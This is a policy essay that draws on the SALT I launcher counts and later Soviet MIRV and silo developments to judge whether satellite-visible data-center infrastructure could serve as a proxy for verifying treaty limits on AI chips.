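# Limiting AI chips by counting visible infrastructure, on the model of SALT I launcher counts

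## The idea of counting visible objects in place of hidden ones

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. States rarely accept an important limit that they cannot check, so verification shapes what they agree to. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) Interim Agreement, which limited the silos and submarine tubes that launch long-range ballistic missiles but did not count the missiles and warheads inside them. Satellite images could show the silos and tubes but not their contents.

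Anyone who wants to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty faces a similar difficulty. The largest AI models are trained on thousands of specialised chips, so one natural way to limit AI is to cap the number of chips. But the chips sit inside buildings that a rival state's inspectors may never enter. A satellite can photograph the buildings and their cooling and power equipment. A cap on those visible things would borrow directly from SALT I, and how well it worked would depend on how closely the amount of visible equipment tracks the number of chips inside.

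### Why a limit needs checking

Some agreements do without verification. In *The Faces of Verification* (1977), Robert Perry, an analyst at the Rand Corporation, divided these into agreements whose signatories trust one another and agreements whose violations would be so obvious or so unimportant that nobody needs to look for them. Neither description fitted the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither obviously fits states competing over AI.

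When parties don't trust each other, weak verification does harm beyond letting a few violations through. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, it makes a party less afraid of getting caught, gives it a new reason to cheat because it suspects the other side will cheat first, and makes the others less likely to stop it if it does cheat. The argument assumes that the parties can tell a weak system from a strong one, which seems fair given how much expert scrutiny these systems attract.

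Verification does not have to be perfect. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, states that no treaty is "100% verifiable". During the SALT years, the American standard was "adequate" verification, which meant high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which also covered smaller violations that might call for a political response. However, the same report finds that the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. The "adequate" standard is a useful guide for a chip ceiling, because it allows an outside estimate some error as long as the estimate would reveal a significant breach in time to respond.

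### Counted items and proxies

*The Fateful Illusions of SALT II* (1979), a magazine article written to oppose the treaty that followed SALT I, describes how American intelligence came to count launchers (silos and submarine tubes) rather than missiles. Satellites could not see inside missile factories, and Soviet crews often moved finished missiles out at night and in irregular batches, but silos were large and hard to hide. The article is partisan and calls launchers the wrong thing to count, but supporters of the talks would not have disputed its account of why negotiators chose them.

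The *counted item* is the object that a treaty's stated limit applies to. A *proxy* is a visible quantity that the parties count in place of a hidden one they want to restrain. In SALT I the launcher was both. In *Reflections The SALT Process* (1979), a US senator on the Select Committee on Intelligence distinguished launchers from weapons, pointing out that a silo is "a hole in the ground" and that the warheads kill people.

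States do this counting with *national technical means*, their own satellites and other remote sensors, which check a treaty without entering the other party's territory. The Congressional Research Service lists photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance, and notes that both governments would run them with or without a treaty. The treaties that rely on the phrase never define it. *Technology and politics*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in the 1980s, gives the likely reasons. American officials did not want to list their more sensitive systems, and a partial list might have left the unlisted ones without the treaty's protection against interference. Soviet negotiators, by American accounts, did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries.

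A counting rule usually links the visible item to the hidden one, and it can overcount or undercount. Under the 1991 START treaty, the Arms Control Association explains, every missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads. A Trident D-5 submarine missile counted as eight even when it carried fewer, so the treaty total was too high. The 2010 New START treaty counted the actual load of each missile but treated every bomber as a single weapon. Applying that rule to the forces of the day, the Federation of American Scientists (2010) counted about 1,650 deployed American strategic warheads instead of the real 2,100, and about 1,740 Russian ones instead of the real 2,600. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base counted as 36 weapons, although the base may have held hundreds. According to the Federation, the United States had wanted to count the real bomber weapons, but Russia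 refused because that would have meant letting inspectors into its storage bunkers. The difference between the treaty count and the real number therefore had little to do with satellites and came partly from what the parties were willing to show.

### What an AI data center consists of

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training AI models or for inference, which means running trained models. Common kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A server holds several of these chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Servers sit in racks, which stand in rows in large server halls. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized machine, holds 72 GPUs. Switches, cables and optical links, together called the *network fabric*, connect the chips so that many of them can work on one task.

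Much of the public knowledge about such sites comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run AI hardware. The buildings need not be networked together.

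The chips, servers, racks and most of the network fabric are indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three kinds of equipment that normally stand outside and that, in combination, distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- Cooling equipment, on the roof or around the walls. From above it usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the side of the building. Their exhaust stacks sometimes show.
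- A substation, which connects the site to the electric grid. In the United States it tends to look like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China and some other countries a rectangular building often covers it, though the cables still come out.

One exception is Amazon's standard data center design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as each rack draws more power. The estimates also use information that doesn't come from satellites. American air-quality permits often list the number and size of the generators, and companies sometimes announce their own chip counts. A state relying only on national technical means would have less information about a country that publishes no permits.

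Electric power links what is visible outside the building to the computing equipment inside, and analysts describe it with two measures. *IT power* is the power the site can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other facility loads. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power needs 120 MW in total at a PUE of 1.2 and 140 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

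Most published PUE figures are averages of energy use over a period. Google's averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Comparing capacities requires the peak value, which tends to be higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, and an observer who picked the wrong one for a given substation would misjudge the IT power by about a sixth. On Epoch AI's figures, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a sensor that measured only the heat or current at one moment would tend to understate what the site could run.

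### Three things a ceiling could limit

A limit on AI chips could apply to chips installed, chips owned, or computing performance. The choice among these matters as much as the choice between limiting launchers and limiting warheads.

Chips installed are the ones sitting in servers with power and cooling, ready to run. This is the quantity closest to the building. If an observer knows the IT power of a site, often itself an inference from the cooling units, and the type of chip, the number follows by division:

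chips installed = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead)

The overhead covers everything else that draws IT power, such as memory, ordinary processors and network switches. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts takes up 1,740 watts of the site's supply, and 100 MW could power about 57,000 such chips. The type of chip is the weak point because satellites can't show it. Where there is no direct report, Epoch infers the type from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time.

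A count of chips owned includes those in warehouses, in transit or waiting for a building. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between the sale of a chip and its deployment. On that assumption, a company that doubled its holdings every year would have about 16 percent of its chips uninstalled, even if it was not trying to hide any. Counting by ownership also raises a legal question that silos did not, because the owner of an AI chip is often not its user. Oracle, for example, owns the site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, and the terms of such rentals are often secret. A national ceiling would have to specify whether it covers the chips on a country's territory or the chips that its companies own or rent anywhere.

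Computing performance is what the chips can do, and it is presumably what a treaty would care about most. The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit precision, meaning with numbers stored in eight binary digits:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

This is a theoretical peak taken from data sheets. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use them. Inference is more likely to use shorter formats, so a treaty aimed at inference might need a different measure.

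A data center's power does not reliably indicate its computing performance, as the two largest sites in Epoch AI's data show. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the highest performance. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW, and New Carlisle at 818,000 H100e. That is about 1,175 H100e per megawatt in Memphis, nearly 50% more than the 790 in Indiana. This ratio, called *performance per watt*, depends on the chips, which an observer cannot see. Perry had the same complaint about missiles, because satellites could measure their size to some extent, but size revealed little about guidance accuracy or the ability to carry several warheads.

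### Four tests for a proxy

Some specialists would put little weight on outside observation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. They include satellite images only as a supplement, among the "less robust mechanisms". Their scheme aims at more than a chip count, since it would check which models, data and code a data center had used. It would also have to rule out *undeclared sites*, facilities holding AI chips that the owner has not reported under the agreement. Many of the technologies, they acknowledge, do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, whereas satellites already photograph data centers. Nuclear history gives some support to starting with the crude method, since Baker finds that all of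 the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. But a crude count is only worth starting with if it tracks the right thing. Four questions help to judge that for any proxy, and the answers may differ for chips installed, chips owned and performance.

An outside observer must be able to recognise and count the object under ordinary conditions. Perry observed that few published assessments of his day gave much weight to bad weather, night, equipment failure or the intervals between satellite passes. The parties can also agree to make things easier to see. SALT II required bombers subject to different limits to have "externally observable differences", so that observers could tell from satellite images which ones carried cruise missiles.

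A count of visible objects can limit hidden ones only if the hidden ones need the visible ones to work. A count of silos, however accurate, would miss missiles launched from trucks. Likewise, counting a visible part of a data center would miss chips that can run without that part, or whose owner can replace it with something less conspicuous.

The number of hidden items that one visible item can hold need not be small, but it has to stay fairly stable. If engineers can fit more into each visible item, the real ceiling rises even though the count stays the same and no one has broken the agreement.

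The time a proxy takes to build affects how much warning the other side gets. If construction takes years, the other side has time to notice a violation and respond, as the "adequate" standard of the 1970s required. If it takes weeks, the violation may become visible only after it is complete. Perry thought a violator might not mind being discovered late, since having a new weapon partly deployed by then could be as useful as finishing in secret. The warning time that matters therefore runs from the first clear sign of a violation to the day the extra capacity starts to work.

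## SALT I: limits on silos and submarine launch tubes

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on May 26, 1972, along with a separate treaty limiting defences against incoming missiles, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The ABM Treaty had no end date. The Interim Agreement would last five years at most, and both governments treated it as a stopgap while they negotiated broader limits. It consists of eight short articles, a Protocol with the submarine numbers, and several pages of statements that the delegations agreed on or read out to each other. The statements contain much of the detail that made the limits checkable.

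The Soviet and American arsenals were growing in different ways. According to the Federation of American Scientists' short history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) a year, while the United States had not increased its number of strategic missiles since 1967. The United States was concentrating on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which put several separately aimed warheads on one missile.

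### Silos: Articles I and II

Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both parties from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. An agreed statement let them finish any launcher already under active construction on the day of signature. The Federation of American Scientists points out that they could not move launchers either, since that would mean starting a new one elsewhere.

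The article does not give a total number of launchers. The usually quoted figures come from a June 10 letter (State Department, 1972) in which Secretary of State William Rogers explained each article to Nixon. Rogers wrote that the United States had 1,054 operational launchers and none under construction, and that the Soviet Union had about 1,618 operational or under active construction. He presented the Soviet figure as an estimate, and the agreement did not oblige the Soviet Union to confirm it.

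A freeze on construction made uncertainty about the Soviet total tolerable. Whether the true number was 1,600 or 1,640, a new silo would have been a violation. A similar freeze could help limit AI chips, because an observer who can't tell how many chips a server hall holds may still notice a new hall being built.

Article I covers silos and the unprotected surface pads of some older missiles, but Rogers noted that it leaves out mobile launchers and launchers for testing and training. The delegations agreed separately that test and training launchers would not increase significantly, which kept either side from evading the limit by labeling ordinary silos as test silos. Test and training launchers could still stand at operational bases, though, and no one could tell from a satellite photograph what a silo was for.

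Under Article II, neither party may convert a launcher for a light missile, or for an older type deployed before 1964, into a launcher for a modern heavy missile. The article was meant mainly to limit the SS-9, the largest missile in the Soviet arsenal. The delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans announced that they would count as heavy any missile with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service, and formally recorded their regret that the Soviets would not agree to a common definition.

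The two sides did agree that modernization could not significantly increase a silo's dimensions, and the heads of their delegations confirmed that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent. Silo size thus served as a fairly loose proxy for missile size. The wording did not clearly rule out making a silo both 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper, which would increase its volume by about half (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, from early June 1972, record Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complaining that the Soviets did not understand the silo rule even though the Americans had spent a long time explaining it.

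### Submarines: Article III and the Protocol

The agreement did set numerical limits for submarines. Article III limits submarine tubes and modern missile submarines to those operational and under construction at signature, plus any that replace older launchers. The Protocol sets a threshold and a ceiling for each country. A country could deploy tubes freely up to its threshold, but each additional tube, up to the ceiling, had to replace an older launcher.

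| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers, on Rogers's figures | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes allowed without replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The American figures in the table show how a trade would work. The United States had 656 tubes on 41 submarines, 16 on each. It also had 54 Titan launchers on land, of a type that dated from before 1964. By dismantling all 54, it could have added 54 tubes and reached the ceiling of 710. Its land-based launchers would have fallen from 1,054 to 1,000, and the combined total would have stayed at 1,710.

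However, the United States could add only whole submarines, and three new ones with 16 tubes each would have brought its total to just 704. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office wrote to help the administration defend the agreements, therefore put the American entitlement at about three boats and 48 missiles.

The Soviet Union could make the same exchange on a larger scale, adding up to 210 tubes beyond its threshold by giving up launchers for its old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles or tubes on older nuclear-powered submarines. This replaced old weapons with new ones while keeping the number of launchers constant. The exchange also had a drawback for the Soviet side, since Kissinger's office considered the old land-based missiles most useful in a first strike and thought the submarine missiles too small and inaccurate to threaten American forces. The launcher count did not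 reflect these differences in age and capability.

It took some argument to decide which submarines to count. Soviet negotiators had kept the G-class, a diesel submarine with short-range missiles, out of the 740. In the June meeting, Kissinger said it would be senseless for the Soviets to exclude these submarines from the total and then claim credit for retiring them, and the American officials decided to tell Moscow so. The Protocol did guard against the Soviets putting modern missiles on the excluded submarines, because a modern missile counts toward the ceiling on any submarine.

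### Modernization, verification and consultation

Article IV permits the parties to modernize and replace their missiles and launchers within the other limits. Rogers explained that the United States could therefore go on converting silos for the Minuteman III missile and submarine tubes for Poseidon. Both missiles carried MIRVs, so the number of warheads could rise under a fixed number of launchers. A chip ceiling that counted only buildings would in effect permit the same kind of modernization, since an owner could replace old chips with faster ones in the same hall.

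Article V has three paragraphs on verification. Each party must use its own national technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law. Neither party may interfere with the other's means, and Rogers gave interference with a satellite in orbit as an example. Nor may either party use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by these means.

The concealment ban has a large exemption, because it does not require any change in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep the roof. The American delegation tried to narrow the exemption with its own statement, which stressed that Article V applied to fitting out and berthing submarines, after the hull has left the building hall. The same exemption would weaken an agreement on AI chips much more, because companies already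 install chips indoors. If negotiators copied Article V word for word, housing chips in an enclosed server hall would count as a current practice, and nobody could object to it.

Both halves of the article go back to the early negotiations. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, which draws on declassified documents, describes informal discussions in late 1970 that produced an implied understanding on non-interference and on concealment beyond established building practices. The Soviet side, like the American side, wanted to protect its own satellites, which probably made the non-interference clause easier to agree on than anything involving foreign inspectors.

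Under Article VI, the parties are to use the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty created. Rogers expected that one party would raise a question based on what its satellites had seen, and the other could supply information to resolve it. The Commission would also consider complaints about interference and concealment, and the parties would use it to agree on procedures for dismantling old launchers and notifying each other. Supplying information was voluntary. Rogers mentioned no power to send inspectors or rule on disputes, so a party that got an unsatisfactory answer could only pursue diplomacy or withdraw.

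Even so, a body of this kind can help answer questions that better cameras could not. An image may show digging near a missile base but not its purpose, which the builder can often explain. The same would apply to a large industrial building with a new substation next to it.

Article VII commits the parties to continue negotiating. Article VIII sets the five-year term and lets either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing party must describe those events in its notice.

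### Why the negotiators chose launchers

The United States began working on verification before the talks opened. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII*, the official collection of American documents on SALT I, a Verification Panel first met during the nine months of preparation in 1969. Kissinger chaired the Panel, which included the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency. Nixon already had some confidence in American verification capability, which he called a "major new factor", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, also from 1969.

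Other candidates for the counted item were hard to verify. One was throw weight, the payload a missile can carry. According to The Space Review, John Meceda, an Air Force captain at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran American spy satellites, followed the verification work in October 1969. He reported that a summary of that work called for controls on throw weight but did not include a way to verify them.

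MIRVs were harder still. A ban on testing them sounds easy to monitor, because a MIRV test releases several objects in space. Unfortunately, American photographic satellites did too. They took their pictures on film and dropped it back to Earth in capsules, two per satellite on the existing models and four on the one in development. Colonel Lew Allen of the same agency went through the features that an observer might use to distinguish a film capsule from a warhead:

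- the time and place of release;
- how quickly the object slowed down in the atmosphere;
- its weight;
- its propulsion.

He found none of them distinctive enough for a precise, verifiable definition of a ban. A rule loose enough to allow the satellites might also have allowed some MIRV tests.

Counting MIRVs at the factory would have required inspectors. According to Kissinger's briefing notes, the Soviet Union was to blame for the failure to limit MIRVs at all. In this account, the United States wanted to restrict testing and deployment, which it considered the easiest activities to verify, while the Soviet Union wanted to restrict production and deployment but would not accept the on-site inspection a production limit required.

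The notes are advocacy, and the United States, which was ahead in MIRVs, had reasons besides verification not to limit them. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* records Nixon's 1970 order for four detailed negotiating options, of which three permitted MIRVs and one banned them. Meceda had also relayed the worry that a test ban would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret tests.

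Limiting launchers also suited American plans. Kissinger's office acknowledged in its notes that the United States did not intend to build more land-based missiles and that its next submarine could not be ready before 1978, even on the fastest possible schedule. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and, without an agreement, could have had 80 to 85 modern ones in five years. The office concluded that the agreement would interrupt Soviet programs without affecting American ones.

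The Soviet Union agreed to the limits partly because the numbers favoured it, and some Americans disliked the bargain for that reason. In testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one witness said the agreement allowed the Soviet Union much higher levels of launchers and throw weight. He called the administration's case essentially "promissory", meaning that it rested on better agreements that were supposed to follow.

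Visibility therefore explains only part of why negotiators chose to count launchers. Both governments also had to accept the limit, and each did so because it left something valuable unrestricted. A chip ceiling based on server halls or power would have to meet the same condition, and a country about to double its number of data centers would have an obvious reason to refuse.

On-site inspection never had strong backing on the American side. At the 1969 meeting Nixon wanted to raise it with the Soviets, but he added that if the United States dropped the demand, it should get something in return. Rogers wanted to avoid making it a major issue. According to the Federation of American Scientists, intensive research went into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory, and American officials had come to think they could do without inspectors for fixed launchers. The briefing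 notes do support the usual explanation for the absence of inspectors in SALT I, Soviet refusal, in the case of MIRV production.

Someone at that meeting asked whether an adversary could neutralize the American verification capability. CIA director Richard Helms replied that it would be very easy. In Article V, the two countries promised not to engage in the kinds of interference and concealment that Helms thought the Soviet Union was capable of.

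### Counting silos and submarines from orbit

American CORONA satellites, which first succeeded in 1960, located the missile sites by photographing large areas at low resolution. GAMBIT satellites, from 1963, took detailed photographs of a small number of targets. HEXAGON satellites, which entered service in 1971, covered areas as large as CORONA did in nearly as much detail as GAMBIT.

A treaty count required area coverage. Close photographs of known bases could confirm the silos there, but only a search of the rest of the country could support the claim that there were no others. By 1968 analysts were confident enough in the search to report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have photographed any that existed. When Nixon's administration canceled HEXAGON in 1969 to save money, the CIA argued in studies that the American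 SALT proposals all assumed the large-scale search photography HEXAGON would provide, and Nixon reversed the decision.

The National Reconnaissance Office, which operated the satellites, was less sure of them than the officials who relied on them. In its memorandum *Verification Papers* (December 1970), a staff member complained that CIA drafts on verification were too optimistic. His office had got some pessimism added to the papers on mobile ICBMs and even to those on fixed ICBMs, the easiest weapons on the list to count.

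Submarines were harder to count. At a Verification Panel meeting in June 1972, Bruce Clarke of the CIA reported that the Soviets had launched a submarine at the end of May and that hull sections for the next one were lined up outside the construction hall. He was unsure whether the launched submarine was number 42 or 44. The Soviets said they had 48 at sea or under construction, and Kissinger considered this consistent with the American count.

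The agreement limited launch tubes as well as submarines, and the number of tubes per submarine was in doubt. Soviet negotiators claimed 768 tubes, or 16 on each of 48 submarines. Clarke thought that between 10 and 13 of the submarines might have only 12 tubes each, which would put the total between 716 and 728. The Soviet Union had to start dismantling old launchers above a threshold of 740 tubes, which lay between the American and Soviet totals. The two governments could therefore agree on the number of submarines and still disagree on whether the Soviets had to dismantle anything. Data centers present much the same problem, because analysts can count buildings under construction long before they have good evidence of what will go inside.

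The officials also had to decide which event would trigger the dismantling. General Royal Allison, the representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, understood that the Soviets considered a submarine under construction once its hull arrived in the construction hall, but Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, said that the United States didn't know when that happened. Gardiner Tucker of the Pentagon noted that the United States could at least keep track of submarines when they went to sea. Rogers used this visible event in his letter a few days later, writing that the Soviets would have to begin dismantling no later than the start of sea trials for the submarine with the 741st tube.

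That choice left a gap. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, asked what would prevent the Soviets from building nine or ten submarines during the five years and not putting them to sea. Smith answered that they could build any number as long as they did not launch them, and that the United States could do the same. If the Soviets tried this, he would regard it as clear bad faith and grounds for withdrawal. Finished but unlaunched submarines would have been like uninstalled AI chips in a warehouse, though much harder to hide.

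The United States could also count removals by satellite. In 1976 the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* identified 59 older Soviet ICBM launchers whose dismantling or destruction was complete or nearly complete, and activity at sites with 49 more. Without satellites, the United States would have had only Soviet notifications to confirm the replacement trades.

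The administration had trouble explaining any of this in public because it had never officially acknowledged that the satellites existed. Smith thought the secret had been "a king without clothes" for ten years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless wanted the documents for Congress to omit any reference to satellites, and the CIA's representative preferred that too. Rogers's letter did mention them, in the example about interference.

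### How the launcher does on the four tests

Silos were about as easy to observe as any weapon because they were large and did not move. An early CORONA satellite orbited for about a day before the Air Force recovered its film, and analysts might wait several more days to see it. The delay hardly mattered for silos, which would still be there when the film was examined. If cloud hid a silo one month, a later mission could try again. Analysts could count submarine tubes mainly because submarines had to pass through a few known shipyards before going to sea.

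A missile also needed a launcher to take part in a prompt attack, so leaving spare missiles uncounted carried some risk but did not make the limit meaningless. This held only while ICBMs stayed in fixed launchers. The United States had wanted to ban land-mobile ICBMs because they were difficult to verify. The Soviet Union objected that neither side had any, and on May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation dropped the demand. It declared instead that it would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet side had not accepted that as an obligation, so the link between missiles and countable launchers depended on Soviet restraint for five years.

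The launcher's greatest weakness as a unit to count was that what it held could change. Launcher counts matched the number of missiles ready to fire fairly well, because each launcher usually held one, but they did not show the number of warheads, and the negotiators knew this when they signed. Their limit on silo dimensions restricted the size of a missile but not the number of warheads designers fitted to it.

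Construction time is the most favourable of the four, although it is easier to estimate for the whole force than for a single silo. At the old Soviet rate of 200 ICBMs a year, a secret program to add 100 would have taken about six months and enlarged the land-based force by 6 percent. The National Reconnaissance Office was planning an average of four HEXAGON missions a year. If they were evenly spaced, about 50 new launchers could have appeared between missions, roughly 3 percent of the Soviet total. Because Article I prohibited starting construction, digging a new silo was already a violation, and analysts could raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission before the silo was finished.

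Early warning of Soviet cheating on launchers was useful to the United States only if it could respond. It could not have added new submarines before 1978, and it had no plans for more silos. According to Kissinger's office, it could quickly put MIRVs on the rest of its Minuteman missiles, which would add nearly 1,000 warheads. The office was thinking of Soviet MIRVs, but the same step would have helped to offset extra Soviet silos. The fastest American response to cheating on launchers would therefore have been to add warheads, which the agreement did not count.

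## What the launcher count missed between 1972 and 1979

The number of launchers, which the Interim Agreement limited, almost didn't change over the next seven years. Both governments declared their forces when they signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, in declarations reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine tubes, exactly as in 1972. The Soviet Union had 1,398 and 950, because it had used its right to exchange old land-based launchers for new submarine tubes. Its total of 2,348 was within ten of the 1972 figure, but its number of warheads had more than doubled.

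### More warheads in the same launchers

A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small final stage called a bus. After the main rocket burns out, the bus manoeuvres and releases the warheads one by one, each toward its own target. The missile still needs only one launcher. The United States put Minuteman III missiles, with up to three warheads each, into 550 of its existing Minuteman silos. It also put Poseidon missiles, which carried an average of nine or ten warheads each, on 31 of its 41 missile submarines.

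The warhead figures below come from *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals. The Soviet figures are the compilation's yearly totals. The American figures are its warhead counts per missile of each type, multiplied by the number of launchers that held that type.

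| | Missile launchers | Warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, end of 1972 | about 2,350 | 2,550 | 1.1 |
| Soviet Union, end of 1979 | 2,348 | 6,700 | 2.9 |
| United States, early 1970, before MIRVs | 1,710 | about 1,700 | 1.0 |
| United States, June 1979 | 1,710 | 6,800 to 7,300 | 4.0 to 4.2 |

The American comparison starts in 1970 because the first Minuteman III went on alert that August. When Nixon signed the Interim Agreement, the American warhead total was already between the two figures. About four fifths of the increase came from submarines, since each Poseidon missile added eight or nine warheads per tube, while each Minuteman III added only two per silo.

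The Soviet totals also include the weapons on 157 bombers. If each bomber counts as a launcher, the ratios fall to 1.0 and 2.7. The 1972 launcher figure includes some still under construction, so the true ratio that year was slightly higher.

The number of Soviet warheads grew slowly at first. Norris and Cochran put it at 2,843 at the end of 1974, only 11 percent above 1972. It then rose every year, and in 1979 it grew by nearly 1,200. Someone who judged the agreement after two years would have concluded that the launcher limit was limiting Soviet warheads too.

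American officials had expected the limit to restrain the Soviet missile buildup. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a critical paper from a conservative think tank, collects their testimony to the Senate. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said the United States had "applied brakes" to the momentum of Soviet missile deployments. General Allison, a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviets would not both put MIRVs on all their SS-9s and deploy new, highly accurate systems, though he called this speculation. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new ICBMs, three of which had MIRVs.

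The SALT II papers contain Soviet figures for November 1978 and June 1979. Between those dates, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers for MIRVed missiles rose from 576 to 608, and the number of submarine tubes for them rose from 128 to 144, while the total number of launchers did not change. At the largest loads the Soviets had tested, the 48 additional MIRV launchers would have added between about 190 and 380 warheads in less than eight months, depending on the types of missile.

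All the warhead totals are partly guesses. Norris and Cochran generally assumed that each Soviet MIRVed missile carried either as many warheads as it could or the number treaty rules assigned to it, though they doubted that every missile did. The Pentagon estimated that the Soviets had 6,000 warheads on January 1, 1980, 700 fewer than Norris and Cochran estimated for the day before, but there was no such dispute over the 2,348 launchers.

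### Bigger missiles in the same silos

The 10 to 15 percent limit on silo growth did little to keep out larger missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports that the Soviets began replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. That is an increase of about 45 percent, though the foundation's 1979 paper puts it above 60. American intelligence nevertheless found no silo that had grown beyond the limit.

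Limiting the size of a silo or a server hall restrains what goes inside only if it is already full. The old missiles evidently left some room, because the SS-19 fit even with the conventional launch method, in which the engine ignites inside the silo. Other new Soviet missiles used a *cold launch*, in which compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine ignites. The defence analyst Colin Gray, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, estimated that cold launch could increase the usable diameter of a silo by up to 50 percent. Without any change to the silo, a missile 50 percent wider and the same length would have 2.25 times the volume.

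In February 1978, the State Department reported to the Senate on the accusations against the Soviet Union. It found that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, because the Soviets had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile. The United States had raised the matter anyway to show how much it cared about the distinction between light and heavy missiles in the next treaty. I see no good legal objection to this finding, but the critics were right that the limit had failed to achieve its purpose.

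### Spare missiles, mobile launchers and bombers

Because the agreement counted launchers, either side could build as many missiles as it liked. Lowenthal (1982) wrote in *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, that satellites could detect raw materials arriving at a missile factory and shift changes there, but not the missiles until they left the building.

Spare missiles matter most if crews can reload quickly. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18, used cold launch, which leaves the silo usable, whereas an ordinary launch damages it. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how fast the Soviets could reload these silos in wartime. Norris and Cochran believe that Soviet crews practised reloading and had some ability to do it, but think it unlikely that anyone would have managed it during a nuclear war. Leaving spare missiles out of the launcher count therefore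 mattered less than leaving out MIRVs, which were ready to fire in the first salvo. Spare AI chips might be more useful than spare missiles, because their owner could install them without being under attack.

Counting launchers would not have revealed the range of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, so the evidence in the dispute over whether it could become an ICBM came from flight tests. The SS-20 used the first two stages of the SS-16, a mobile ICBM then in testing. The Heritage Foundation warned that the Soviets could give the SS-20 intercontinental range by adding a third stage or lightening its payload. American analysts had also concluded from test signals that it flew with about 2,000 pounds of ballast, which the Soviets could replace with fuel. The State Department replied that the SS-20 could reach western Alaska but not the 48 contiguous states, and that the United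 States would detect the tests needed for a longer-range version.

The agreement left out bombers, which favoured the United States. In 1979 the United States declared 573 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union 156. Counting bombers along with missile launchers reduces the Soviet lead from 638 to 221. Bombers also vary more than missiles in what they carry. Norris and Cochran estimate that an American bomber on alert carried about 22 nuclear weapons on average, while several hundred of the bombers that counted under SALT rules were in storage in Arizona.

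### The special-purpose silos

In 1973 American satellites found about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet missile fields. If they were launchers, they plainly violated SALT I and would have added about 9 percent to the Soviet land-based missile force. The Soviets said the silos were launch control facilities, protected underground posts from which crews fire missiles.

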